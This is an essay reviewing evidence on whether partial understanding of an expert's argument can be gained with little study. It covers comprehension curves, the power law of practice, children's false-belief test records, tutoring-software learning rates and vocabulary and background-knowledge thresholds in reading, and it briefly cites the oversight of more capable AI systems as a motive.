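# Is partial understanding of expert reasoning cheap, and how would we test it?

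## What would it mean for partial understanding to be cheap?

Someone partially understands an argument if they can do some of what full understanding allows, such as telling a sound version of the argument from a flawed one, but can't produce the argument themselves. People constantly rely on partial understanding when they have only hours to assess an argument from an expert who has spent years on the subject. A judge listens to a statistician, a minister reads an epidemiologist's briefing, or an investor hears a geologist's case for drilling. The argument may also come from a machine, and how easily people can gain partial understanding matters most for those who have to oversee AI systems more capable than they are.

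Partial understanding is cheap if a small share of an expert's study time yields a large share of the understanding that a given task needs. Nobody knows in general how much understanding a given amount of study yields. A listener who studies for a tenth as long as the expert might gain a third of the expert's understanding, and that might be enough to catch a bad argument. Or the listener might learn some vocabulary and little else, and need years of study before the understanding became useful. The definition doesn't specify the task or what "understanding" means, and the answer could change with either.

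### Five things that "understanding" can mean

Natural selection is a convenient example, because the argument is short and people still get it wrong. Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, point to decades of studies that found misconceptions among students and among many of the teachers who are supposed to teach it. To understand natural selection could mean any of the following, in roughly rising order of difficulty:

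1. Restating the conclusion. The listener can say that species come to fit their surroundings because some individuals survive and breed more than others.
2. Answering questions about the argument, for instance what happens to the animals that lack the useful trait, or why offspring must inherit it.
3. Telling a sound version from a flawed one. A test of this ability is a discrimination task. Given two accounts of the giraffe's neck, the listener rejects the one in which giraffes grew longer necks because they needed to reach high leaves, and keeps the one in which longer-necked giraffes ate better and left more young.
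4. Applying the idea to a new case, such as bacteria that survive an antibiotic.
5. Producing such an argument, as a biologist does who works out how selection could have shaped a trait that nobody had explained.

Each level of understanding may take a different amount of time and effort to reach. Someone can learn to restate the conclusion in a minute and might learn to answer questions about it in an afternoon, but most people who study biology for years never produce a new argument of this kind. Partial understanding could therefore take little effort for one purpose and a lot for another, and evidence about one level doesn't necessarily apply to the next.

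The order is also only rough, since a technician can apply a formula to new cases for years without being able to spot an error in its derivation. Difficulty also varies within a level, and it varies enormously for discrimination tasks. Untrained people may believe in good faith that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them, and a short lesson may well correct that mistake. A flawed argument is harder to detect when it comes from a specialist who wants it to pass. We therefore learn little from a claim that laypeople can learn to tell good arguments from bad in a few hours unless we know who wrote the bad ones.

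### The comprehension curve

A comprehension curve plots a person's measured understanding of a body of reasoning against hours of study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarises the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A listener's own report therefore cannot replace a test. Zero on the curve should be the score expected from guessing, which is 50% on a discrimination task with two options. Someone who gets 70% right on that task has covered 40% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

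Suppose that 1,000 hours of full training bring a listener to about 100% understanding. One possible curve for understanding after t hours is 1 − exp(−t/200). Each hour closes about half a percent of the remaining gap, so the earliest hours add the most. After 100 hours, the listener is at 39%.

If understanding follows an S-shaped curve, the same listener understands almost nothing after the same effort. For example, the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−(t − 500)/80)) is under 1% after 100 hours. Its midpoint is at 500 hours, and the scale of 80 sets how steeply it rises around that point. It reaches 12% at 340 hours and 88% at 660. A step curve is the extreme case, with no understanding before some hour, such as 500, and full understanding from then on.

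| Hours of study | Early gains | S-shaped | Step at 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | under 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 39% | under 1% | 0% |
| 200 | 63% | 2% | 0% |
| 500 | 92% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99% | 100% |

These numbers, including the 39%, are illustrations, not estimates. No study has yet measured the whole curve for hard technical reasoning. But the arithmetic still shows some points that are easy to miss.

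The three curves nearly coincide at 1,000 hours, so an exam at the end of training cannot distinguish them. Only tests in the early hours can, and even then it would be hard to tell the S-shaped curve from the step, since both stay near zero for a long time. Similarly, a listener who has studied for 100 hours and feels no wiser cannot tell from that feeling whether they will start to understand the subject at hour 400 or never will.

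The amount of understanding the task needs matters as much as the shape of the curve. If 30% is enough, the early-gains listener gets there after about 71 hours and the S-shaped listener after about 432, a sixfold difference. If the task needs 90%, they take about 461 and 676 hours. So even when gains come early, a task that calls for near-expert judgment still requires a lot of training, nearly half of the full amount.

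Both hours of study and background knowledge could have a threshold, a point below which more adds little to understanding and above which more adds much. If background knowledge has one, the understanding of two people who study an argument for the same 100 hours might grow quite differently, because they started out knowing different amounts.

### Bruner's hypothesis and inferential distance

The psychologist Jerome Bruner gave the hopeful view its best-known statement in *The Process of Education* (1960). He hypothesized that any subject can be taught effectively "in some intellectually honest form to any ..." (quoted in Smith, 2002, *Jerome Bruner and the process of education*). He thought schools had wasted years by putting off important subjects as too difficult. His remedy was the spiral curriculum, in which pupils meet the basic ideas of a subject early and return to them repeatedly,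 adding to them each time, until they command the full formal apparatus. He also thought pupils should learn the structure of a subject, meaning the few general ideas that connect its details, because it makes later learning easier.

This rested on Bruner's conviction that a scientist at the frontier and a child in third grade are engaged in the same activity, and that the difference is "in degree, not in kind". He was writing about the learner's age and did not discuss hours of study. If his view is extended to a comprehension curve, though, it implies that early study gives the learner some real understanding, on which later study builds, and that the curve has no long flat stretch at the beginning.

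In *Jerome Bruner, The Process of Education*, a critical review of the book in the Nonpartisan Education Review, Ralph Raimi objected that every phrase in the hypothesis requires explanation and that it becomes "more or less tautological" under dissection. If "some honest form" can contain as little of the subject as the teacher likes, no lesson could count against the claim. The claim has content only when someone specifies what the pupil must be able to do afterwards. The five levels are meant to specify this.

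A definition on the forum LessWrong describes inferential distance as the number of steps or concepts a person still needs before they can understand a point. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, observes that explainers usually fail by taking one step back towards what their audience knows when they need to take two or more. He writes that the conclusions of a modern discipline can be "a hundred inferential steps" from anything that everybody accepts.

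Yudkowsky describes a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. Physicists find this a strong argument because they have learned from the history of their science to give simplicity great weight, but someone without that training finds it mildly interesting at best. That listener concludes that the biologist is infatuated with a theory, and the biologist concludes that the listener is stupid. Yudkowsky argues that a clear argument has to start from what the audience already accepts and proceed step by step, because the audience won't follow an explainer who starts further along.

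He suggests that people make this mistake because humans evolved in hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, where everyone shared the same background knowledge and a speaker rarely had to explain more than one new concept at a time. This explanation is speculative, and the essay reports no measurements, but the observation about missing steps does not depend on the evolutionary explanation.

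The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because inferential distance counts steps, and a step might take a minute or a month. A hundred steps at half an hour each would take fifty hours, which is far less than a thousand. It matters more whether a listener who has taken half the steps has learned anything useful. If each step is useful by itself, understanding rises steadily, much as Bruner would expect. If the steps are useful only once the last one is in place, understanding follows a step curve, however good the explanation.

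The storybook experiments of Kelemen and colleagues are relevant to both positions, though they were not designed to test either. In the first, an experimenter spent ten minutes reading a ten-page picture book to 28 children aged five or six and 33 aged seven or eight. The book described pilosas, invented mammals whose insect food moves into deep, narrow tunnels when the climate changes, so that animals with thin trunks can eat and breed while most of those with wide trunks cannot. Before and after the reading, the children answered questions about separate facts and then had to explain in their own words why the population had changed. They got credit for understanding only if they combined the facts into an explanation based on differential survival and showed no sign of thinking that individual animals acquire useful traits during their lives.

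Among the younger children, 11% gave such an account beforehand and 54% afterwards. Among the older ones, the share rose from 42% to 90%. Many could also apply the idea to an animal they had not seen before, including 43% of the younger group and 79% of the older. The children who came back three months later showed no significant loss. There was no comparison group, so the questions asked during the hour-long session may have taught the children something, but they seem unlikely to have produced so large a change alone.

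This is about as little effort as understanding can take, and it was enough for applying an idea to a new case. The result counts against Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because the book followed a path close to the one his essay asks for. The researchers started from what many young children already know, that animals need food to stay alive and that offspring resemble their parents, and the book then added one fact per page.

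The children also learned how natural selection works, whereas his biologist wanted the listener to see why one should believe that it happened. That takes a sense of what counts as evidence and how much weight simplicity deserves, which a book about an animal that does not exist could hardly teach. A person who has to accept or reject an expert's argument needs this second kind of understanding at least as much as the first, and the children's ten minutes with a book about pilosas is no evidence that it can be taught as quickly. Kelemen and colleagues describe the lesson as the beginning of a learning process, and did not try to teach adult-level detail or the origin of new species.

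### Degrees of understanding and degrees of usefulness

Many philosophers contrast understanding with knowledge. A person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, but understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin and others hold that people with such a grasp can do things that others cannot. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. Alison Hills calls this ability "cognitive control". Someone might accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. That person would lack the ability to work with the connection and draw further inferences from it.

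Other philosophers, such as Kareem Khalifa, reply that these abilities are nothing special and that ordinary knowledge involves them too. We can probably measure understanding without settling this dispute, since both sides expect a person who understands to be able to do more than someone who doesn't.

The lower end of the scale is harder to settle. Suppose someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it had been in acid, but knows nothing about how acid does this. Bradford Skow denies that this person understands why the paper turned red. Others would say that people in cases like this have some understanding, though perhaps not a lot. If they are right, an expert can give someone a little understanding in a single sentence, and partial understanding is always cheap in a sense that helps nobody. This is a good reason to define "cheap" relative to a task.

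Understanding can also vary in degree along several dimensions at once. *Explicating objectual understanding* (Baumberger, 2019) proposes three: how well the person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in holding it. A listener who adopts a correct theory on an expert's authority may do well on fit and justification but very badly on use. A single percentage on a comprehension curve hides that difference unless the test is explicit about which ability it measures.

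Elgin's example of a low degree of understanding is an eight-year-old who thinks that human beings descended from apes. The belief is strictly false, since on the more sophisticated account humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But the child is better off than one who thinks we descended from butterflies. Elgin concludes that understanding can rest on falsehoods if they are true enough for the purpose. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, agrees that the child has made progress but disputes the conclusion. On his account, people can recover true beliefs from a partly inaccurate statement, and their understanding consists of those true beliefs.

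Whoever is right, the child's understanding is useful for some questions and harmful for others. The child will correctly say that humans are more closely related to chimpanzees than to butterflies. But if asked whether chimpanzees are our ancestors, the child may well confidently say yes, while a child who had never heard of evolution might have said "I don't know".

Understanding most of an expert's argument can likewise be of little use for checking it. Suppose a ten-step proof has an error in the eighth step. A listener who has mastered the first six steps understands most of the proof, can explain it to others, and would score well on many reasonable tests, but can't find the error. Someone who knows only the narrow topic of the eighth step, and couldn't say what the proof is for, might find it in a few minutes.

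## Do learners improve smoothly or in jumps?

The early-gains, S-shaped and step curves differ most in how a single learner progresses from week to week. Psychologists have recorded this progress for about a century, mostly by timing people as they repeat a task. Their published curves are usually smooth, but that smoothness is partly real and partly a result of averaging many people together.

### The laws of practice

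In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a single formula for how people speed up with practice, on tasks ranging from making cigars to reading inverted text. Their power law of practice gives the time a person takes on the Nth attempt as T = a + bN^(−c), where a is the best time the person could ever reach, b is how much longer than that the first attempt takes, and c sets how quickly this excess shrinks. If a is zero and c is 0.5, a person who takes 100 seconds on the first attempt takes 50 on the 4th, 25 on the 16th and 12.5 on the 64th.

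The rival formula is an exponential, T = a + b·exp(−cN), in which every attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between T and a. It has the same shape as the early-gains curve. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that it describes individual people better than the power law does, and that the power law appears when researchers average the results of people who learn at different speeds.

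Suppose one learner removes 20% of the remaining excess at every attempt and another removes 2%. Their average excess shrinks by 11% on the first attempt, by about 4% on the eleventh and by about 2% on the thirty-first, because the fast learner soon has almost no excess left and the average then shrinks at about the slow learner's rate. The average improvement slows much as it would under a power law, even though each learner's rate stays constant.

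Under both formulas, gains also shrink steadily from the first attempt. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2023) point to clear exceptions. In most of the kinds of task they analysed, they found more support for a delayed exponential, which has a slow stretch before the large gains. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009), which analyses long practice at a simple assembly task, also treats the power law as only a first approximation. The learning curve contained slumps and breakthroughs, and the researchers traced one slump to a mismatch between the learner's skill level and the surroundings in which the learner had to use that skill.

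The laws of practice describe how people get faster at tasks they can already do. A person who makes cigars faster each week could already make one in the first week, whereas someone who meets a hard argument may not be able to follow it at all. The disagreement about partial understanding is mostly about what happens before a person can do the task, so these laws give only limited support to the early-gains curve.

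### How an average hides jumps

If 100 learners each suddenly go from knowing nothing to knowing everything, ten of them on each of ten days, their average score out of 100 rises by ten points a day. A chart of the average is a straight line, even though no learner improved gradually. The chart would look the same if every learner had gained ten points a day.

The two groups do differ in how their scores spread around the average. After five days, the first group has fifty people at zero and fifty at 100, while everyone in the second group is at 50. A researcher who publishes only averages leaves out this difference. The storybook experiment by Kelemen and colleagues has the same limitation. More children could explain natural selection after the reading, but we can't tell from that alone whether each child learned the idea gradually or all at once.

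The psychologist William Estes made the general point in 1956, when theories of learning relied heavily on smooth curves from groups of rats. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam returned to it in 2004. They analysed individual animals quantitatively and found that conditioned behaviour tends to appear abruptly in each one.

Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, challenged their conclusion. He recorded individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser and fitted each rat's record with a type of curve that can rise gradually or almost vertically. The rats often started responding late, but their responding then increased relatively gradually. An exponential curve with a response threshold fitted the records equally well. In that model, the rat learns something on every trial but responds only once the learning is strong enough. A sudden start in behaviour is therefore compatible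 with steady learning. All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady learning look sudden.

### Following one child at a time

The most detailed records of individual people come from young children doing a task unrelated to technical argument. In a false-belief test, a child watches or hears about someone moving a ball from a basket to a toy box while its owner is away, then says where the owner will look for it. Most three-year-olds name the toy box, where the ball is, while most five-year-olds correctly name the basket. Group averages rise from 20–30% correct at three to about 80% at five, and textbooks tend to describe a shift around the fourth birthday.

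Baker, Leslie and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind task*, repeatedly tested 52 children in the United States and Britain between the ages of three and five. For each child, they compared the hypothesis that the child's rate of passing had changed at some point with the hypothesis that it had stayed the same.

The order of a child's passes and failures can show whether their pass rate changed. Suppose two children each pass five of ten tests, but one fails the first five and passes the rest, while the other alternates between failing and passing. A simple version of the calculation treats every pass rate as equally likely beforehand and every gap between tests as an equally likely moment of change. On those assumptions, the first record favours a change by about 13 to 1. The alternating record gives odds of about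 1.2 to 1 against a change, which is close to no evidence. Ten tests can therefore reveal a jump, but showing that a child's pass rate stayed the same takes a much longer record.

Science News' *Learning curve not so smooth* reports that the children were tested every two to six weeks over one to two years, and gives the following counts.

| Pattern over the whole period | Children |
|---|---|
| Passed the first three tests | 9 |
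| Failed repeatedly, then passed consistently | 5 |
| Improved in some other way | 22 |
| Started out failing and did not improve | 4 |
| Sometimes passed and sometimes failed throughout | 10 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |

None of the 52 children moved gradually and steadily from failing to passing, which is evidence against smooth improvement. But only five made a clean jump, so the results give little support for jumps either. Even five may be too many, because the tests were so far apart that a child who improved over three or four weeks could look like one who improved overnight.

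One pattern among the 22 children who improved in some other way was a rise from a 12% chance of passing to a 50% chance. Guessing between the basket and the box would give about 50%, so a child who passes 12% of the time has a definite wrong idea. A rise to 50% might mean that the child has lost the wrong idea without gaining the right one. That is progress of a sort, but it would count as no understanding on a comprehension curve that puts zero at the guessing score.

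Baker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the same unsteadiness. Flynn, O'Malley and Wood (2004) picked 21 preschool children who failed most of the tasks at the start and tested them monthly for six months. The group average improved steadily, but nine of the 21 began to pass and later failed again.

Nobody was teaching these children about false beliefs, and their memory and language were improving along with whatever the test measured. An adult who studies an argument for a month has a mature brain and a teacher or a text, so the proportions in the table don't carry over to adult learners. The warning about averages still applies, as does the finding that one correct answer is weak evidence of lasting understanding.

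### Old and new ideas side by side

The wavering makes more sense if learners can hold an old way of thinking and a new one at the same time. The psychologist Robert Siegler developed the microgenetic method, which means testing the same child many times while a skill is changing. In work on addition and sorting objects into categories, he found that children's approaches came and went in waves before they settled.

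A child adding 3 and 5 might count all eight fingers from one, start at five and count on three more, or remember the answer. A child who discovers counting on still counts from one on some problems, often for a long time, but gradually uses the better method more. The discovery may be sudden, but the child's results improve slowly because the older method remains in use.

Records of single arithmetic problems show similar instability. *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach* tracked individual children's answers to the same problem over repeated attempts. In about 20% of the series for addition problems and 15% of those for multiplication, the child followed every right answer with a wrong one. Slips of attention must account for part of this, and a child can also answer correctly by luck. But the first right answer does not reliably mark when a child learned the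 problem.

Adults who learn about natural selection may go through something similar. A student could reject the flawed account of the giraffe's neck, and a week later say that polar bears turned white because they needed to. If so, partial understanding is better described as a probability of using the right idea on a given occasion than as a fixed amount. A listener who judges an expert's argument once would then have some chance of falling back on the wrong idea, and a single earlier test would not show how large that chance is.

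### Signs of a true discontinuity

In 1992, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed that psychologists look for specific statistical signs of a jump before claiming that a child has moved to a new stage. They took these signs from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies systems in which a small, smooth change in a cause can produce a sudden change in the outcome.

One equation can describe both smooth improvement and jumps. Let x be the learner's state, from low to high, and let a be the push towards understanding, which increases with more study or an easier problem. Suppose the learner settles where x³ − 3x = a. For any a between −2 and 2, there are two stable states, one low and one high. As a increases, the learner stays in the low state until a reaches 2, when x jumps from −1 to 2. If a then falls, the learner stays in the high state until a reaches −2, when x drops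 from 1 to −2. In the more general equation, x³ − bx = a, the jump disappears when b is zero or negative, and x rises continuously with a.

Two of the signs, bimodality and hysteresis, follow directly. Bimodality means that if many learners take the test at the same time, their scores should cluster near the bottom and near the top, with few in the middle. Hysteresis means that a learner moves up at one point and falls back at a different one. To test for it, an experimenter might present a series of arguments in which the flaw becomes steadily easier to see, then a series in which it becomes harder. With hysteresis, people would start to notice the flaw late in the first series and keep noticing it well into the second, even at levels of difficulty where they had missed it before.

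Bimodality is easy to measure but easy to misread. If half the students in a class took a relevant course last year, their scores may form two clusters even though no student improved in a jump. Testing the same students repeatedly rules out that explanation. Hysteresis is also hard to interpret when the subject is an argument, because people may do better as the difficulty is lowered again simply because they learned from the earlier, easy examples.

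The theory also predicts that performance fluctuates more as a learner approaches a jump, so a child who wavers for a few weeks and then passes consistently would fit it well. The ten children in Baker's experiment who both passed and failed throughout would fit well only if the approach to a jump can last more than a year.

### How practice pays off in school courses

The largest body of evidence for gradual gain comes from teaching software that records every answer students give. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students in 27 datasets. The courses covered mathematics, science and languages, from late elementary school to college.

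They divided each subject into knowledge components, which are small units of skill. For example, knowing that in 30 − 2 × 8 the multiplication comes first is one component. Their model predicts the log odds that a student answers correctly, meaning the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log odds = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

T is the number of times student i has already practised component k. The first bracket is the starting level, which combines an overall average θ, an adjustment θᵢ for the student and an adjustment βₖ for the component. The second bracket is the learning rate, which has the same three parts.

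The typical student started at about 65% correct, after lectures and reading but before any practice. Each round of practice added 0.09 to the log odds of a correct answer, and students typically needed about seven rounds to reach 80%, the threshold for mastery. Starting levels varied widely. A typical student in the lower half began at 55% and needed about 13 rounds, while one in the upper half began at 75% and needed about four. Learning rates varied so little that a typical slower learner needed eight rounds and a typical faster one needed seven. The number of rounds predicted performance much better than the number of days elapsed, which is a reason to treat the hours on a comprehension curve as a stand-in for what the learner did in them.

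Two other groups found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, confirmed it for over 15,000 students who used mathematics software made by Carnegie Learning, which employs all three. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports nearly parallel learning curves for college chemistry students who started well prepared and those who did not.

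The evidence that students learn at similar rates is weaker than these replications suggest, because they rely on the same kind of model. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the model to 26 of the 27 original datasets and reproduced the published result. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each component, which made a difference in 20 of the datasets they could compare. The estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. The average learning rate also rose in 18 of the 20.

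A minority of very long practice sequences had dominated the original estimates. In one online college course, 16% of the sequences ran to more than ten attempts and supplied 80% of the data. Lee and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the early attempts look different. Learning may be fastest at first, as the laws of practice imply. The software also moves students on once they succeed, so later attempts come disproportionately from struggling students. Their analysis doesn't separate these explanations, so it gives only modest evidence that gains come early.

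A more basic limitation is that the model assumes every student improves smoothly, so it cannot detect jumps. Suppose that students have fully mastered 65% of the components before they practise and know nothing of the rest, and that each round of practice gives them a 7% chance of mastering each missing component in one jump. The average score would then reach 79% after seven rounds and 92% after twenty. Koedinger's typical values for smooth learning give 78% and 92%. Learning rates alone therefore cannot distinguish jumps from smooth learning. Individual answers could, because in the jump example a student who has mastered a component never gets it wrong again.

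The same figures imply that partial understanding takes a nearly proportional share of the work. On the smooth version, the first of seven rounds produces about a sixth of the total gain. The first round is therefore only slightly more productive than the average round, and students don't have to pass a threshold before they benefit.

If partial understanding can be gained with little effort, that may happen before practice begins. The students had already attended lectures and done the reading, and the data don't show what they could have done without them. In *Critique of Paper*, an essay on his website, Justin Skycak makes the related objection that one student may learn far more than another from the initial instruction and need far fewer practice problems, yet have the same learning rate. A person who has to judge an expert's case usually gets only the initial instruction, such as a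 talk or a document, and no practice problems. The 65% doesn't measure how much that instruction teaches, because it also includes whatever the students knew before the course.

### Ideas that take weeks

An argument that takes weeks to learn contains many components. If it has a hundred, and each needs seven three-minute rounds of practice, the learner needs 35 hours. Even if the learner masters each component suddenly, this will happen at different times for different components, so the number mastered will rise fairly smoothly. Comprehension of the whole argument could therefore grow gradually even if the old dispute about whether learning is gradual or sudden were settled in favour of sudden leaps.

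That reasoning applies to how many pieces a person has, but checking an argument often depends on how the pieces fit together. Koedinger and colleagues used only descriptions of each course in which every task needs a single component. This is sensible for measuring learning rates, but it leaves out tasks that combine components, which matter most here. A student might master all hundred components at a steady pace but not see until the last week why the third step of a proof makes the eighth necessary. Or the student could learn the overall plan first, from a good lecture, and the details later.

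The false-belief tests and the course data are not enough to decide between these possibilities, and the laws of practice are even less help. The children were acquiring one idea over a year or more without instruction, and the students were acquiring small skills a few minutes at a time. The evidence does show that a smooth group average doesn't prove that each person's understanding grows a little with every hour. There is also little support for the belief that understanding normally arrives in one leap after a long blank period, since only five of 52 children showed anything like that, on a task with a single idea to grasp.

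## Is there a minimum of background knowledge below which little is understood?

The students in Koedinger's data had attended lectures before they practised, so most of them already had some of the knowledge the exercises assumed. Someone new to an expert's argument may have none. If that person understands almost nothing after an hour of explanation, while someone with slightly more background understands a lot, then partial understanding takes little effort only for people who already know enough. Researchers have looked for a minimum level of background knowledge mostly in reading, where they can measure what people know about a topic, give them a text on it and test what they understood.

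### The ecology test

In the most direct study, *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019) tested 3,534 American high-school students on their knowledge of ecology and then on their comprehension of texts about ecosystems. *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, describes the design. The students came from 37 schools. In one part of the knowledge test they decided which of 44 words had to do with ecosystems, and in another they answered multiple-choice questions about facts. The 34 comprehension questions asked them to summarise the texts, recognise opinions and incorrect information, and reason further from what they had read. Some of these questions come close to a discrimination task.

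Among students who scored below about 59% on the knowledge test, those who knew more understood the texts hardly any better than those who knew less. The slope relating comprehension to knowledge was 0.18 in this range and 0.81 above it.

The researchers found the bend with broken-line regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown point k. If x is a student's knowledge score, the model predicts:

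comprehension = a + b₁x, when x is at most k

comprehension = a + b₁k + b₂(x − k), when x is above k

A computer finds the value of k and the slopes b₁ and b₂ that give the smallest total squared error. The researcher then checks whether the bent line fits better than a straight one by more than its extra flexibility would explain.

This method will also find a bend in a smooth curve. Suppose comprehension were the square of knowledge, with both measured from 0 to 1. It would rise smoothly, with no threshold. But if students were spread evenly along the knowledge scale, the best-fitting broken line would bend at 0.5, with a slope of 0.5 before the bend and 1.5 after it. Toms and Lesperance (2003), in *Piecewise regression*, a guide to the technique for ecologists, compare the sharp bend with three models in which the slope changes gradually. It is therefore safer to read the 59% as the region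 where comprehension starts to rise faster than as a threshold below which students understand nothing.

Guessing could also have flattened the lower line. The bend came at a score of 33.5, or 59%, so the test had about 57 points. If each of the 44 words counted for one point and the other questions had four options, a student who answered at random would get about 22 points on the words and three on the rest. Students who knew nothing would therefore average about 44%, and luck would spread their scores between roughly 18 and 33 points. Differences in that range reflect little of what students know, so they could hardly predict comprehension even if every bit of knowledge helped. On the same assumptions, 59% is only about a quarter of the way from the average guessing score to a perfect score, which is a fairly modest minimum.

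A floor effect on the comprehension test would look similar to a minimum level of background knowledge. If the questions were too hard for the weaker students, most of them would score about the same however much they had understood, and easier questions might have shown steady progress.

The study was also correlational. The researchers didn't teach the students any ecology, and students who knew a lot about ecosystems may also have read more widely or paid more attention in school. O'Reilly and colleagues found that students' knowledge of a different topic could not fully account for the pattern, which is some evidence that knowledge of ecosystems in particular mattered. But showing that crossing the bend causes better comprehension would require teaching ecology to a random half of the students below it.

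Students who recognised "ecosystems", "habitat" and "species" as relevant were more likely to be above the bend. Recognising "bioremediation" and "fauna" predicted this less well. This suggests that the minimum, if there is one, consists of basic ideas rather than specialist detail. Memorising the three words would presumably not help much, since recognising them is mainly a sign of having learned something about the subject.

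### Attempts to find the bend elsewhere

O'Reilly and colleagues planned to look for thresholds in other topics, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest study is *Vocabulary, text coverage, word frequency and the lexical threshold in elementary school* (Ludewig, Hübner and Schroeder, 2022), which estimated the share of words that each of 924 German fourth-graders knew in four short texts, based on a vocabulary test and the frequency of the words in children's books. Comprehension rose faster once children knew more than 56% of the words, with a confidence interval from 52% to 60%. The similarity to O'Reilly and colleagues' 59% is probably a coincidence, because their figure is a share of test points, not of words in a text.

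Even below the bend, German children who knew another ten percentage points of the words scored about 0.7 points higher on a 20-point test. Ludewig and colleagues report slopes of 6.59 below the bend and 7.89 above it. Given their standard errors, that difference is too small to explain why the bent line fits significantly better than a straight one. The 7.89 may instead be the increase in slope at the bend, which would make the upper slope about 14.5. On either reading, children who knew more words scored higher on both sides of the bend. Allowing the relationship to curve explained only 2.6 percentage points more of the variation in children's scores than a straight line did.

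There is more evidence for a related threshold in decoding, the ability to recognise written words. ETS, the testing organisation where O'Reilly and his colleagues worked, replicated the finding with new data, and ROAR's *The Decoding Threshold* examines the threshold in 19,272 observations of American middle- and high-school students. But adults who can read an expert's briefing are already well above it.

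Background knowledge may also determine whether careful study helps. McNamara found that students who tended to preview a college science text benefited only if they had enough prior knowledge.

### How many of the words must a reader know?

Researchers who study reading in a second language have argued since the 1980s about what share of the words in a text a reader must know to understand it. The two best-known answers are 95% and 98%. Getting from 95% to 98% requires learning many more words, because the additional words are rare. *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension* (Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe, 2011) reports estimates of 3,000 to 5,000 word families for 95% and 8,000 to 9,000 for 98%. A word family is a word plus its inflections and regular derivations, such as "inform", "informs" and "information".

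In 1989, the linguist Batia Laufer put the threshold at knowing 95% of the words in a text. She asked learners of English to underline the words they did not know in an academic text, then used a translation test to correct their reports. The 95% mark best separated learners who scored at least 55% on a comprehension test, the lowest passing grade at Haifa University, from those who scored lower.

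In 2000, Marcella Hu and Paul Nation concluded that readers need to know 98% or 99% of the words in a text to understand it adequately, although they tested no group at that level. They gave 66 students one of four versions of a short story, in which invented words replaced none, 5%, 10% or 20% of the text. They counted comprehension as adequate if a reader got at least 12 of 14 multiple-choice questions right and also did well enough on a written recall test. Nobody who knew only 80% of the words met this standard. On the multiple-choice test alone, only three of 16 readers reached the required score at 90%, and only a minority did at 95%.

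Both figures depend on a pass mark. In the second experiment, the average multiple-choice scores were 6.1, 9.5, 10.2 and 12.2 as the share of known words rose from 80% to 100%, so comprehension grew throughout. Schmitt and colleagues therefore set out to measure how comprehension changes with the share of known words. They tested learners in eight countries on 120 words from two articles, one about climate change and one about exercise in mice, and on 30 invented words. The learners also took a comprehension test with 30 questions per article. Schmitt and colleagues excluded anyone who claimed to know more than three of the invented words or left too much of the comprehension test blank, which reduced the sample from 980 people to 661.

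Schmitt and colleagues found that average comprehension rose from about 50% among readers who knew 90% of the words to about 75% among those who knew them all. The rise was nearly linear, at about 2.3 points for each additional percentage point of words known, and they found no threshold. The trend is a poor guide to any one reader's comprehension, because at every level about a third of readers were more than roughly 15 points from the average.

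Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025), in *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, show how a pass mark can create an apparent threshold. They gave Hu and Nation's story to 94 postgraduates, most Chinese, at a British university, and added a version with 98% of the words intact. They then counted how many readers reached each of three pass marks that earlier researchers had used.

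| Pass mark | 90% of words known | 95% known | 98% known | 100% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 86% passed | 95% | 89% | 95% |
| 70% | 59% | 82% | 82% | 95% |
| 85% | 23% | 27% | 61% | 91% |

With the lowest pass mark, knowing 90% of the words appears to be enough. With the middle pass mark, the big improvement comes between 90% and 95%, and with the highest it comes after 95%. The average scores were 70%, 74%, 82% and 90%, which suggests no particular minimum. An earlier replication, *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension* (Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues, 2023), also gave little support to the 98% figure. According to Webb and colleagues' summary of that replication, scores tended to rise with the share of known words but varied greatly at each level.

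This is evidence against a threshold among readers who know at least 90% of the words in a text. It doesn't contradict the ecology result, because Schmitt and colleagues had no readers below 90%, and a person can know every word of a text and still lack the background for it. In their study, readers who knew all the words averaged 76% comprehension on the article about climate, a familiar topic, and 62% on the one about mice. Schmitt and colleagues attribute most of this gap to background knowledge, though some of it may come from differences between the texts and questions.

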